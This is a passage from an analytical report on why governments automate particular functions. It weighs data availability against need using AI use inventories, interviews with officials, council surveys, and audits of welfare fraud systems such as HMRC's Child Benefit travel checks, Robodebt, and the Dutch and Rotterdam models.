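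The type of AI differs by function. In social protection, which includes benefits and employment services, 40% of the systems learn patterns from data and only 3% interpret images or other sensor readings. In public order and safety, the largest group, at 37%, interprets images and sensor readings, which Arias Sierra links to surveillance and monitoring. An employment service can predict who will find work from files it has kept for years, but a police force that wants to recognise faces or vehicles may first have to install cameras. In that case, the data result from the decision to automate. The claim that agencies automate what they already have records for therefore seems to fit welfare better than surveillance, though many cameras were no doubt in place before anyone connected them to AI.

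Case counts by country depend on much besides need. Tech Watch has 77 cases from Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, and 34 from Poland, which has more than 35 million. Estonia's government moved its records online early, which would support the explanation that governments automate where they have data. But Estonia may also report its projects more diligently, and the two explanations cannot be separated using this collection.

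The Latin American database described by the OECD held about 700 systems in March 2025. The most common functions there resemble those in Europe, but the systems do different things within them. Enforcement is the largest category in Latin America, followed by public services and engagement, which is the largest in Europe. Enforcement here includes predicting where rules will be broken, recognizing faces or objects and supporting inspections, but also registering and certifying data, which need not involve policing anyone.

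The database's sources may also have affected its contents. Researchers compiled the Latin American entries from publicly available information, whereas governments supplied many of the European ones. The OECD uses this difference to explain why 70% of the Latin American systems are in operation, while 58% of the European ones are still planned, in development or in pilots. Public sources seldom describe projects that have barely begun. They may also cover facial recognition more than tools for sorting office mail, which would inflate the share of systems used for enforcement.

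The OECD takes some reassurance from the similar rankings in the three collections. But the rankings could agree because the collections share a bias, since all of them depend on projects that someone chose to publicise or report. New collections are not always independent of the old ones either. *AI projects in the public sector* (Aimi and Giaccardi, 2026) describes a census of 1,765 projects from 2018 to 2025, two-thirds of them European, which its compilers cross-checked against Tech Watch. The census records the type of data each project used, so it bears more directly on the selection claim than most inventories do. But it covers only existing projects, so it cannot show whether the functions without projects lacked data.

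Collections like these can also influence later choices. A European Commission report advises administrations to apply AI where it creates the most public value, and it identifies promising fields by analyzing more than 1,600 Tech Watch cases. Past use is some evidence of what is feasible. But if agencies chose those uses because the data were available, advice based on them will steer later agencies toward similar uses, regardless of the need elsewhere.

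### The US federal inventory

The United States has the most detailed national list of government AI uses. A presidential order required federal agencies to publish their uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than in 2024. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the official file as tables, lists 3,611. Of these, 1,040 were deployed, 1,919 were in pilots or at an earlier stage, 314 had been retired, and the rest had no stated stage.

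Science is the largest topic, with 758 uses, followed by administrative functions (424), information technology (394), law enforcement (285), and health and medicine (272). Service delivery has 150 and benefits processing 56. These counts are incomplete because agencies left the topic blank for many uses. A change in reporting moved science into first place. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 in a year. NASA told FedScoop that its strategy and actual use had not changed much, and that it had begun to include research projects it had previously left out.

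About nine in ten of the law enforcement entries come from two departments. Brookings counts 170 at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that law enforcement makes up around 62% of the Justice Department's deployed uses, while most of the department's earlier-stage projects concern administration and IT.

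Politics seems to explain at least some of the growth in AI use at Homeland Security better than the availability of data does. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that the uses reported by Immigration and Customs Enforcement nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 51. The agency's records are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, but a new administration had made immigration enforcement a priority. Reporting rules also changed over the same period, so some of the increase may not reflect new uses.

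Other comparisons count against a simple link between records and automation. The Social Security Administration holds decades of earnings and benefit records on most American workers, yet it reported 33 uses of AI, while the Department of Energy reported 340. Size and capacity also seem to matter. In 2025, agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each, mid-sized agencies 48 and small ones 5. Brookings suggests that missions explain part of the gap and that staff and money for experiments may explain another part. Contractors had worked on 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, so what companies sell may influence which functions agencies automate, alongside the records they hold.

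In the inventory, federal agencies must also label a use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant legal or material effects. They applied the label to 445 uses, or 12.3% of the total. These include 130 law enforcement uses, which is 46% of all uses in law enforcement, compared with about 9% elsewhere. The low overall share is consistent with advice to begin where risk is low, but law enforcement is a clear exception. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the 445.

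The high-impact label is only a rough guide to expected harm, because it depends on the kind of decision a system supports, not on how many people its mistakes would affect. Agencies also assign the label to their own systems. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, more than any other agency, and called only two of them high-impact.

The share of uses that agencies flagged changed partly because the definition changed. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting rights or safety, and they flagged 16.5%. The 2025 rules replaced significant influence with a test of whether the AI was the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their flag, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than half of the explanations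 were that the AI did not meet the new test. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for systems that the rules presume to be high-impact but the agency judged not to be. Adding these back would raise the 2025 share to about 15%, close to the 2024 figure.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the new definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said it was much easier to tell whether AI was part of a decision than whether it was the principal basis. This matters for the selection claim because an inventory can understate the risk of automation when a person signs the final decision but relies heavily on a score.

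### What volume alone would select

Judging whether agencies follow data or demand requires a measure of demand. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI for bureaucratic productivity* provides one for the UK. It lists 377 online central government services and estimates that people and businesses complete about 965 million transactions with them a year. The paper uses government figures for 118 of the services, which account for most of the transactions, and estimates the rest from visits to each service's web page.

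One service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million of the 965 million transactions, while the median service handles about 44,000. Most of the transactions are lookups and similar exchanges that need no official decision. The 201 services identified as requiring an official's decision handle 143 million transactions a year.

To estimate how much of that work software could do, the researchers matched each of the 201 services to tasks from an international list of occupations, such as filing records or verifying information. They counted a service as highly automatable if at least three-quarters of its tasks were routine. The method does not account for whether the records are in good order, so it estimates what an agency might choose to automate if it considered only volume and routine.

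Such an agency would start with driving services. The two agencies that handle driving licences, vehicle records and driving tests have the most transactions, and all 20 of their services pass the threshold. The Department for Work and Pensions also has many transactions, but benefits are among the least routine topics, along with childcare and national security. The table compares these findings with the inventories, though the categories match only loosely, and the transactions are British while the systems come from many countries.

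| Function | What UK volume and routine suggest | OECD review (of 200) | Europe (of 1,805) | US federal (of 3,611) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving and transport | First choice: highest volume, highly routine | No separate category | Within economic affairs (325) | 79 |
| Benefits | High volume, less routine | No separate category | Within social protection (147) | 56 |
| Tax | Many services, often with businesses | 9 | Within general public services (573) | No separate category |
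| Police and courts | Outside the estimate | 47, including disaster management | 260 | 285, law enforcement only |
| Health care | Outside the estimate | No separate category | 205 | 272 |

Judged by volume, transport is the strongest candidate for automation, yet it has only 79 of the American uses. The mismatch is smaller than it seems, partly because the states handle most licensing in the United States and partly because an AI inventory leaves out automation that doesn't use AI. Checking whether a car is taxed, for example, takes only a database lookup, which the British government automated without AI. The researchers assumed that most services that only provide information were already automated, and they had no measure of how much of the remaining routine work was. A function may therefore be missing from an AI inventory because agencies automated it early and thoroughly, using the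 rich records that the selection claim emphasises.

Civic participation is an exception. Few governments would choose it if they looked only for large numbers of routine transactions, yet it has more cases in the OECD's collection than the courts or the police. Caseload may still explain much of the activity in the courts. The British estimate cannot be used to test this, because it covers only central government services and leaves out the police, the health service and local councils. It also counts new applications but not the work of maintaining existing ones, so it includes 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the work on almost 1.4 million people who already receive it.

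The busiest services are also not necessarily those where need is greatest. The less routine services in the study include claims for disability allowances and help with funeral costs, where a late or wrong decision can do far more harm than a mistake on a licence renewal. An agency that prioritised volume and routine would automate driving licences first, and so would one that prioritised data, since routine services usually produce tidy records. Counting automated systems therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations in this case.

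### What the lists leave out

Some omissions follow from the reporting rules. The US inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings adds that it does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting programme launched in 2025. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), also lets agencies report many ordinary commercial products in consolidated form, on the ground that listing each one would be impracticable. As a result, a chatbot that thousands of employees use may have no entry of its own, even though a small research prototype has one.

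Secrecy also keeps information out of the inventories, perhaps most of all for the functions of greatest interest here. The Department of Justice (2025) said in its 2024 inventory that it had withheld some information because it was sensitive for law enforcement. Mistakes and gaps are common even where nothing is secret. After an earlier review, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that 15 agencies update their inventories with required information and make the data consistent with the guidance. According to Brookings, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 edition still lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. AI Analytics rightly treats a blank as unknown, because an agency that did not answer may still have done the work.

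In most countries, outsiders have even less information. Only 6 of the 36 countries in the OECD's 2026 survey have an open register of government algorithms. Most lists are also static, so an entry can remain after the agency has abandoned the system. The OECD found few published updates when it tried to follow up cases from its earlier work.

The definition of AI matters as much as the reporting. HMRC's comparison of airline records with Child Benefit claims was record matching, which an agency could reasonably leave off a list of AI systems. The OECD notes that many people would not count Australia's Robodebt scheme, which produced 470,000 incorrect debt notices, as AI either. Testing the selection claim requires a list of all automated systems, including the rule-based and record-matching programs that make up much of what tax and benefits agencies run.

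Inventory entries also give little information about scale, since a system that handles millions of claims would count the same as one that handles a few dozen laboratory images. Comparing the 56 American uses in benefits processing with the federal benefits that eligible people forgo therefore does not show that the government neglects need. A few large systems could help claimants more than hundreds of small ones, or could make their situation worse. The inventories do not measure need, so any ranking of functions by need has to come from another source.

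The most serious gap in the inventories is the functions that agencies considered but did not automate. The US inventory is better than most in this respect, since it includes projects not yet deployed and systems that agencies have retired. But it lists only ideas that became projects, so a plan like the invented agency's search for non-claimants would not appear if officials dropped it for lack of data.

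## How officials say they choose: evidence from interviews

When researchers ask why an agency adopted or rejected an AI tool, officials cite money, staff shortages, vendors, lawyers and the opinions of particular directors. They often mention data too, but nearly always as an obstacle.

### Inside three American agencies

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who work on services such as child welfare. They wrote to the leaders of 19 state, city and county agencies that had used or considered AI. Four agencies replied and three took part. Six interviewees were directors or managers, six built or evaluated the tools, two led frontline staff and two were frontline workers. Most of those with a say in decisions about AI wanted their agency to use more of it.

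Several interviewees said that winning over other leaders was one of their biggest difficulties. One manager's team had built a tool that scored reports of possible child maltreatment, to help staff decide which to look into. The agency evidently had enough data to build the tool, but never used it because one director opposed it. She belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had been called into child services, and she assumed the algorithm would not have helped her. The manager believed it would have rated her an extremely low risk.

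Lawyers also influenced decisions. Some had advised agencies not to build a decision tool because its scores might become evidence in a lawsuit. A frontline worker who had tested a tool for deciding when children could return home feared that attorneys would quote a reassuring score against the caseworkers' judgement. One agency leader avoided the attorneys because, in this leader's view, they considered only the risks.

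An employee in research and development came closest to making the critics' complaint. When agencies discuss what a tool should achieve, this person said, "the outcomes tend to be the things the agencies are interested in", such as federal targets, and not what matters to the people they serve. The remark is somewhat more credible because the speaker was criticising an employer, and had done so often enough that colleagues were tired of hearing it. Few other leaders or developers shared the concern, though interviewees said that many frontline workers did. The remark is also weaker evidence for the substitution claim than it first appears, because an agency that answers to a federal target would probably pursue it with or without a model.

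Interviewees described data mainly as extra work. One frontline worker objected to the idea that staff only had to push a button. Somebody has to make sure that people enter records consistently, and agencies differ in which details they record. At another agency, a researcher warned that a new tool would mean more data entry for frontline staff. Colleagues suggested software that would fill in the fields automatically, but the developers did not control the system that contained those fields. In both cases the tool created a need for records, whereas the claim that governments automate the functions that have data assumes that the records come first.

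Kawakami and colleagues asked how people decided about a given tool. They did not ask why an agency had worked on child welfare instead of some other function, so the interviews are only indirect evidence on whether governments automate the functions that have data instead of those that need it. Interviewees were also explaining decisions they had helped to make, and an official is unlikely to tell an outsider that the agency built something because the data was available. The researchers acknowledge that some interviewees may not have been fully open, and they think these agencies were more advanced than most in their approach to AI.

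Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 managers and analysts in one large public institution for *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They found tension between operational managers and analysts, including in-house analysts who understood both the technology and the institution and were gaining influence. These in-house analysts might favour projects that suit the records they know, but the study is about how AI changes power inside an organisation and does not test this.

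### What purchasing rules let in

Many local governments buy their AI, so vendors make some of the choices about what to automate. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

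The textbook way for a city to buy something is a request for proposals, in which the city states what it needs and vendors compete to supply it. In one city, ten employees scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three for a live demonstration. This process starts from a need, but nobody has to compare that need with those of other departments.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by other routes. Employees can buy subscriptions below a set price on a government purchasing card, sign up for free tools, accept donations, or join a contract that another government has negotiated. A procurement director said the spending limits are meant to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. But price is a poor guide to risk when the product is software. In one city, an employee used a free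 transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. An IT leader there said his department often learned of cheap purchases only afterward. Another city sends even gifts through a central review.

Vendors also add AI features to products that cities already have, under existing contracts, and several employees had struggled to switch them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) quotes a British council officer who is also concerned about "AI arriving without us making a decision".

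In such cases the vendor chooses the function, presumably favoring tasks that many customers share. Its choice may well depend on the data it can get rather than on the city's own records. Companies could therefore be selecting functions that have data even if the governments that buy from them are not. Johnson and colleagues did not interview vendors, so their study cannot show whether this is the case.

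Cost was the reason employees gave most readily for buying or refusing a system. Several described systems their cities had turned down as too expensive, while another was enthusiastic about a generative AI pilot that had cost $5. Concerns about harm had less influence unless someone had the authority to act on them. One IT director rejected a vendor that called basic performance figures proprietary, which she could do because city policy made her review compulsory. In other cities, reviewers objected and the purchase went ahead anyway. One official told Kawakami and colleagues that a tool for assessing road conditions had steered investment towards some of the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods, and that the vendor refused to explain why.

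Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, and large cities are over-represented. But the routes the interviewees describe come from written rules, and the researchers checked these descriptions against the cities' procurement handbooks. This part of the evidence therefore depends less on memory or candour than most interview evidence does.

### Money, staff and data in the surveys

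Surveys can show what share of officials give each of these reasons. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) reports on AI in English councils, which the association represents. The association wrote to senior IT officers or other responsible officers at all 317 councils and received 104 responses, some of them carried over from a survey a year earlier. It warns that these may not represent the other councils. Respondents picked the three biggest benefits they saw in AI and the five biggest barriers to using it.

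| Consideration | Among the three biggest benefits | Among the five biggest barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cost savings, 49% | Lack of funding, 62% |
| Staff | Staff productivity, 70% | Lack of capabilities, 56%; lack of capacity, 52% |
| Need or purpose | Managing demand or backlogs, 39%; outcomes for service users, 26% | Lack of clear use cases, 43% |
| Data | Not offered | Lack of data infrastructure, 38% |
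| Politics | Not offered | Lack of support from political leaders, 4% |

The most popular benefit was more efficient services, at 74%. Better outcomes for the people who use those services came well behind, which fits poorly with the idea that need drives adoption. However, the form did not list good data as an attraction, so the survey could record data only as an obstacle. The 4% for politics also covers only politicians who hold AI back, not those who push for it.

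The councils' uses of AI fit their answers about efficiency. Of the 99 that were using or exploring AI, 84% had applied it to internal work such as personnel, minutes and procurement, compared with 44% for adult social care and 31% for children's social care. Generative AI was being used or explored by 83%, and predictive AI by 20%. That may be one reason data ranked only fifth among the barriers, since drafting minutes with a language model doesn't require data on past cases.

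Two-thirds of the councils that bought AI from suppliers said they had difficulty working out where it could add value. This suggests that some started with the technology and then looked for a use. One officer told Fenning that people feel they must say they are doing something with AI but don't know what problem they want it to solve.

Fenning spoke to 35 people from 22 organisations, including councils, central government and private firms, and reviewed 101 published case studies. Only 12 of the case studies claimed or expected savings that a council could take out of its budget. Time saved by salaried staff does not reduce spending unless posts are cut, and few interviewees wanted that. The clearest savings came where a council could stop paying an outside supplier. Swindon had paid over £600 for a short document in an easy-to-read format, and now produces one for 7 to 10 pence. A finance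 director looking for savings would therefore start with bought-in work such as translation, whatever the state of the council's records. Officers also struggled to get funding for pilots whose benefits they could not yet quantify, which favours tasks whose results are easy to count.

Officials in the United States also often give staff shortages as a reason to automate. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that is wary of automating public jobs, cites Idaho's head of human resources, who was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people, especially enrolling residents in benefits. The city council president in Williamsport, Pennsylvania, suggested that AI could help with permits as tax revenue shrank. A shortage of clerks who enrol people in benefits is both a budget problem and an unmet need, so statements like these can support either explanation.

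Other British surveys rank the obstacles in a similar way. *Lack of staff and funding hinder AI progress* (Ames, 2025) reports that 93% of county and unitary councils in a County Councils Network survey named staff capacity as a barrier, and 71% named funding. Academic reviews can give data more prominence because of how they select their material. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* drew its 13 data-related challenges from 43 papers and the comments of 21 experts. Its search covered only papers that mentioned data or information along with a word such as "barrier" or "obstacle". This method can describe the problems with data in detail, but it cannot show whether they matter more than a lack of funding.

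Poor data does not always stop an AI project. *Local government data is not AI-ready by default, new report warns* (Horton, 2025) describes findings by the Open Data Institute and the technology company Nortal that many councils were piloting AI although most of their datasets were unfit for it. This is evidence against the idea that officials choose functions because the records are good, though they may still choose ones for which some records exist. *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) describes a study of 208 UK councils in which the faster adopters had built strong data foundations. The study compares councils, not functions, and a council with money and specialists is likely to have both better data and more AI.

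Missing data can also determine what governments automate even when officials put funding first. Suppose the invented benefits agency lists ten ideas in order of need and can afford three. It has no records for the top four, so it funds the fifth, sixth and seventh. If a survey asked its managers what held them back, they could truthfully answer money, because a larger budget would have let them fund the eighth, even though the missing records determined which functions they automated. Detecting this would require each agency's list of rejected ideas, with the reason for each rejection, which none of these surveys collected.

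### Why officials stop

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. Most cancellations had more than one cause. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 of the 61 (51%), criticism or protest from civil society in 26 (43%), critical media investigations in 24 (39%) and legal action in 19 (31%). Governments' own concerns about privacy, bias or fairness contributed to 13 (21%), and political intervention to 8 (13%).

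The categories do not include missing or unsuitable data, which may explain some of the doubts about effectiveness. The timing of the cancellations is more informative. Agencies were already using 31 of the systems when they cancelled them, and 18 of those 31 cancellations followed a government review or a legal challenge. In these cases, agencies seem to have begun weighing the risks seriously after launch and under outside pressure. The sample favours such cases because disputes in court or in the newspapers are easy to find. Only three of the 61 systems ended during investigation or development, when a lack of records would be most likely to stop a project.

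Fenning's case studies include a few decisions from that early stage. Westminster council wanted to find bus shelters with advertising that were missing from its business rates register. The team considered building an AI tool, but decided to check each site by hand using online street images. In Warwickshire, a project on access to food found that a simpler statistical method was 95% accurate, compared with 63% for the AI model it had tried first. Neither choice depended on how much data the council had.

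Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has also dropped projects before they reached full use. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*, counts at least half a dozen shelved prototypes. Two that Tech Monitor describes are A-cubed, meant to help jobcentre staff guide people into work, and Aigent, meant to speed up disability benefit claims. Officials said it was hard to make AI systems scalable and test them thoroughly, and spoke of "frustrations and false starts". A model that the department introduced in 2021 to detect benefit fraud is still running, although Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that it has brought only minimal financial return. Critics would expect the department to drop tools meant to help claimants and keep one that checks up on them, but so would anyone who thinks that ministers care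 more about fraud. The reasons officials gave do not include a shortage of records.

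## Welfare fraud detection: evidence from inquiries and audits

Auditors and inquiries have examined several welfare fraud detection systems, and they can check what officials say against internal documents. All three explanations of automation are plausible here, because benefits agencies hold long records on claimants, ministers want savings and some of the losses are large. The mission goal is also clear, since a benefits agency should pay people exactly what they are entitled to.

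### Child Benefit and the airline records

Once a Child Benefit claim begins, HMRC may hear nothing from the family until the child turns 16. Parents who move abroad without reporting it can keep receiving money for years. HMRC knew this was a common cause of error, but its checks mainly caught people who had told some other part of HMRC that they were leaving. In 2021 officials saw that they might find the others using the Home Office's travel records.

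The Digital Economy Act, which gave HMRC access, required a pilot. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office found 4,262 who, according to airline data, had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death, and the National Audit Office reports that experienced staff removed another 527 after finding evidence in payroll records that these claimants still had UK jobs. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

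In May 2025 staff held a workshop to plan a larger version of the exercise. They had expected to use people from the tax credits teams, who knew compliance work, but those people were not free in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from a foreign employer. Staff at the workshop therefore moved the payroll check to the end of the process so that inexperienced staff would not have to do it first. No senior official owned the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

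Two other changes made matters worse. Claimants who had flown to European Economic Area countries now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout began. Some parents had to explain absences from before their child was born.

HMRC stopped a family's payments each time it opened an enquiry, and it opened 229 in the first week of September 2025. Managers realised in mid-October that something was wrong, but HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October. At the end of the month, managers stopped opening enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check and restored 5,327 payments. HMRC's own records already contained evidence that these claimants worked in the UK, so it lacked trained staff rather than data.

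The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting all the matches that HMRC investigated. HMRC's 61% figure excludes people the payroll check had already cleared.

| Outcome, as of April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
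| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC says the figure fell from 54% to 38% because, once the problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. That probably lowered the standard of proof, so some ineligible claimants may have kept their payments. The fall does not necessarily mean that the travel data had become less reliable.

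Press counts from the first months are out of date. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave monthly totals in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. At the end of December 2025, HMRC had found only 8% of closed cases ineligible. The share reached 41% in February and settled at 39% by July, after HMRC reversed some decisions at claimants' request. It was low at first because eligible families mostly answered quickly, while the cases of people who had left stayed open for months. The final figure may include a few eligible people, because HMRC ends the payments of anyone who does not reply.

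### Did the data or the need come first?

Child Benefit claimants moving abroad were a known problem before HMRC had the travel records, but HMRC first estimated the loss at only £10 million to £30 million a year. That is at most a ninth of its £270 million estimate for all Child Benefit fraud and error in 2024–25. HMRC told the auditors that the first estimate was conservative because it left out payments saved in later years.

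The pilot's random sample allows a better estimate. It found 2,245 ineligible claimants among 200,000, or 1.1%. At that rate, about 77,000 of the 6.9 million families on Child Benefit would be ineligible. At £27.05 a week, the rate for a first child, the loss would be roughly £100 million a year. This crude calculation suggests that the need was several times larger than HMRC had thought. An agency that ranked problems by its first estimate would probably have passed this one over.

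Data did narrow the choice, though. Other common causes of error for HMRC include teenagers leaving education and children going to live with someone else, and travel records help with neither. The records gave HMRC a new, cheap way to solve a different problem. HMRC forecast gross savings of £389 million over five years for a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. These figures include some smaller compliance work. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect a return of 3 to 1 from work on fraud and error.

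The Treasury funded extra staff in the autumn 2024 Budget because of interim results from the pilot. The Budget counted on £350 million in savings, but Marks expects less. To limit the shortfall, HMRC and the Home Office are considering searching a longer period for absences, this time with safeguards against opening enquiries about trips from before the claim. HMRC therefore started with a need and access to data let it act, but the savings forecast is helping to drive the expansion.

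### What HMRC measured

HMRC aims in this work to limit losses and to pay the right person at the right time. During the rollout it counted compliant claims, non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but it had no targets or direct measures for claimants' experience. The total number of complaints about Child Benefit checks did not rise, which was reassuring but misleading, because calls from people under enquiry rose from 4% of open cases in the week of 15 September to 19% in the week of 3 November.

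HMRC had predicted in its equality assessment that eligible claimants would face a small extra administrative burden. It did not ask its own customer service specialists to review the letters, and it did not test the long form. Afterwards it could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible families had waited, on average, for their money. A simple count of cases by region might have revealed the problem in Northern Ireland, where HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants, 744 of whom were eligible. Some people there fly out of the UK and return through Ireland over the land border, so airline data record only their departure.

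The evidence for substitution is mixed. HMRC used similar indicators for its older Child Benefit checks and in the pilot, so the travel data did not create the imbalance. But removing the payroll check made the imbalance matter more, because a travel match could now stop a payment with little other evidence. The measures then gave managers no early sign of the harm.

The savings would probably still exceed the costs if the costs were counted more fully. If each of the 14,156 people cleared by April 2026 bore a cost of £1,000, the figure used for a wrong flag in the invented benefits agency, the total would be £14 million. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout. But £5.3 million of the £14 million would have fallen on people whom the payroll check later cleared, and HMRC could have avoided most of that by waiting for trained staff.

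HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flights, and gives people a month to reply before it suspends payments. According to Marks, HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries by late July, and found almost half of the claimants in those cases ineligible. If eligible people again reply sooner, the final share found ineligible will be higher.

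### Robodebt and the annual income figure

Australia went further and removed the human check. Its benefits agency had long compared claimants' declared income with tax records, and staff investigated the differences. In 2015 the government set up the programme that became known as Robodebt. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the new system treated every discrepancy as an overpayment, sent a demand for repayment and left the claimant to disprove the debt. If the claimant did not answer, the case went to a debt collector.

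Many of the discrepancies came from comparing records that covered different periods. Australian unemployment benefit depends on income in each fortnight, but the tax records generally gave a total for the year. The system divided the annual total evenly across the fortnights when it had no fortnightly figures.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income, truthfully declares none and claims benefit. To keep the rules simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She is due the full A$500 in each fortnight without work. The system instead averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each. At that income she would be due only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment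 of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

Averaging annual income is accurate only for people whose income stays the same all year, and people in steady work seldom need unemployment benefit. Australia's welfare agency still recorded the results as money recovered or due. By 2019 it had counted more than 734,000 overpayments worth A$2 billion. In 2020, after a legal challenge, the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

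A Royal Commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". It traced the idea to a proposal that officials gave the social services minister early in 2015, when the government was looking for welfare savings. Government lawyers had already advised that averaging did not fit the law. The version of the proposal that went to cabinet nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was needed, and the 2015 budget included expected savings of more than A$1 billion.

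This history counts against data availability as the main cause. The agency had used tax records for years before 2015, so the records cannot explain why the scheme began then. The search for savings can explain both the timing and the increase from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Data availability does explain Robodebt's method. Staff could obtain payslips showing fortnightly pay from employers, but collecting them took time, and the tax office had already supplied annual totals. Much of the expected saving came from using those totals instead of the fortnightly figures the law required. Robodebt supports the substitution claim more strongly than the Child Benefit case does, because the gap between proxy and goal widened sharply when software replaced the investigators. Staff had sometimes relied on averages before, but the new system did so on a mass scale.

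### Three Dutch systems

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also began with political pressure. In 2013 news reports revealed that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently, and ministers and members of parliament demanded a crackdown. From about that time the tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Until 2018 the model's inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality.

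The Dutch tax authority often demanded that the parents it pursued repay a full year's childcare benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the nursery's fee. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using data on nationality. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

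The model helped decide whom officials examined, but how much those people had to repay depended on a harsh interpretation of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A better model would have changed who was harmed without preventing the harm. The demand for a crackdown influenced the choice to automate more than the available records did.

Rotterdam's model shows more clearly how past enforcement shapes a system. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored about 30,000 residents on social assistance, the basic Dutch welfare payment, to decide whom to call in for a check. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' impressions of a person. It was trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations to predict their findings, which mixed deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped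 using it. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* later obtained and tested the model, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer fraud detection model, Smart Check. It scored new applications for social assistance so that the city could settle doubts before it paid anyone and a debt built up. The designers limited the model to 15 inputs, excluded nationality and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Early tests still showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the designers reweighted the training data until the gap shrank.

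Amsterdam then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications over three months in 2023. The model was still biased, but now it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Although the city had plenty of records, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam dropped it after spending about €500,000. The city could stop before the model came into routine use because it had set conditions in advance and compared the model with its own staff.

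### The UK work department's models

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, introduced its best-known model in response to a type of fraud it had already noticed. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance, a loan against their first payment. They once had to attend an interview to get one. After DWP let people apply online, it suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Civil Service World.

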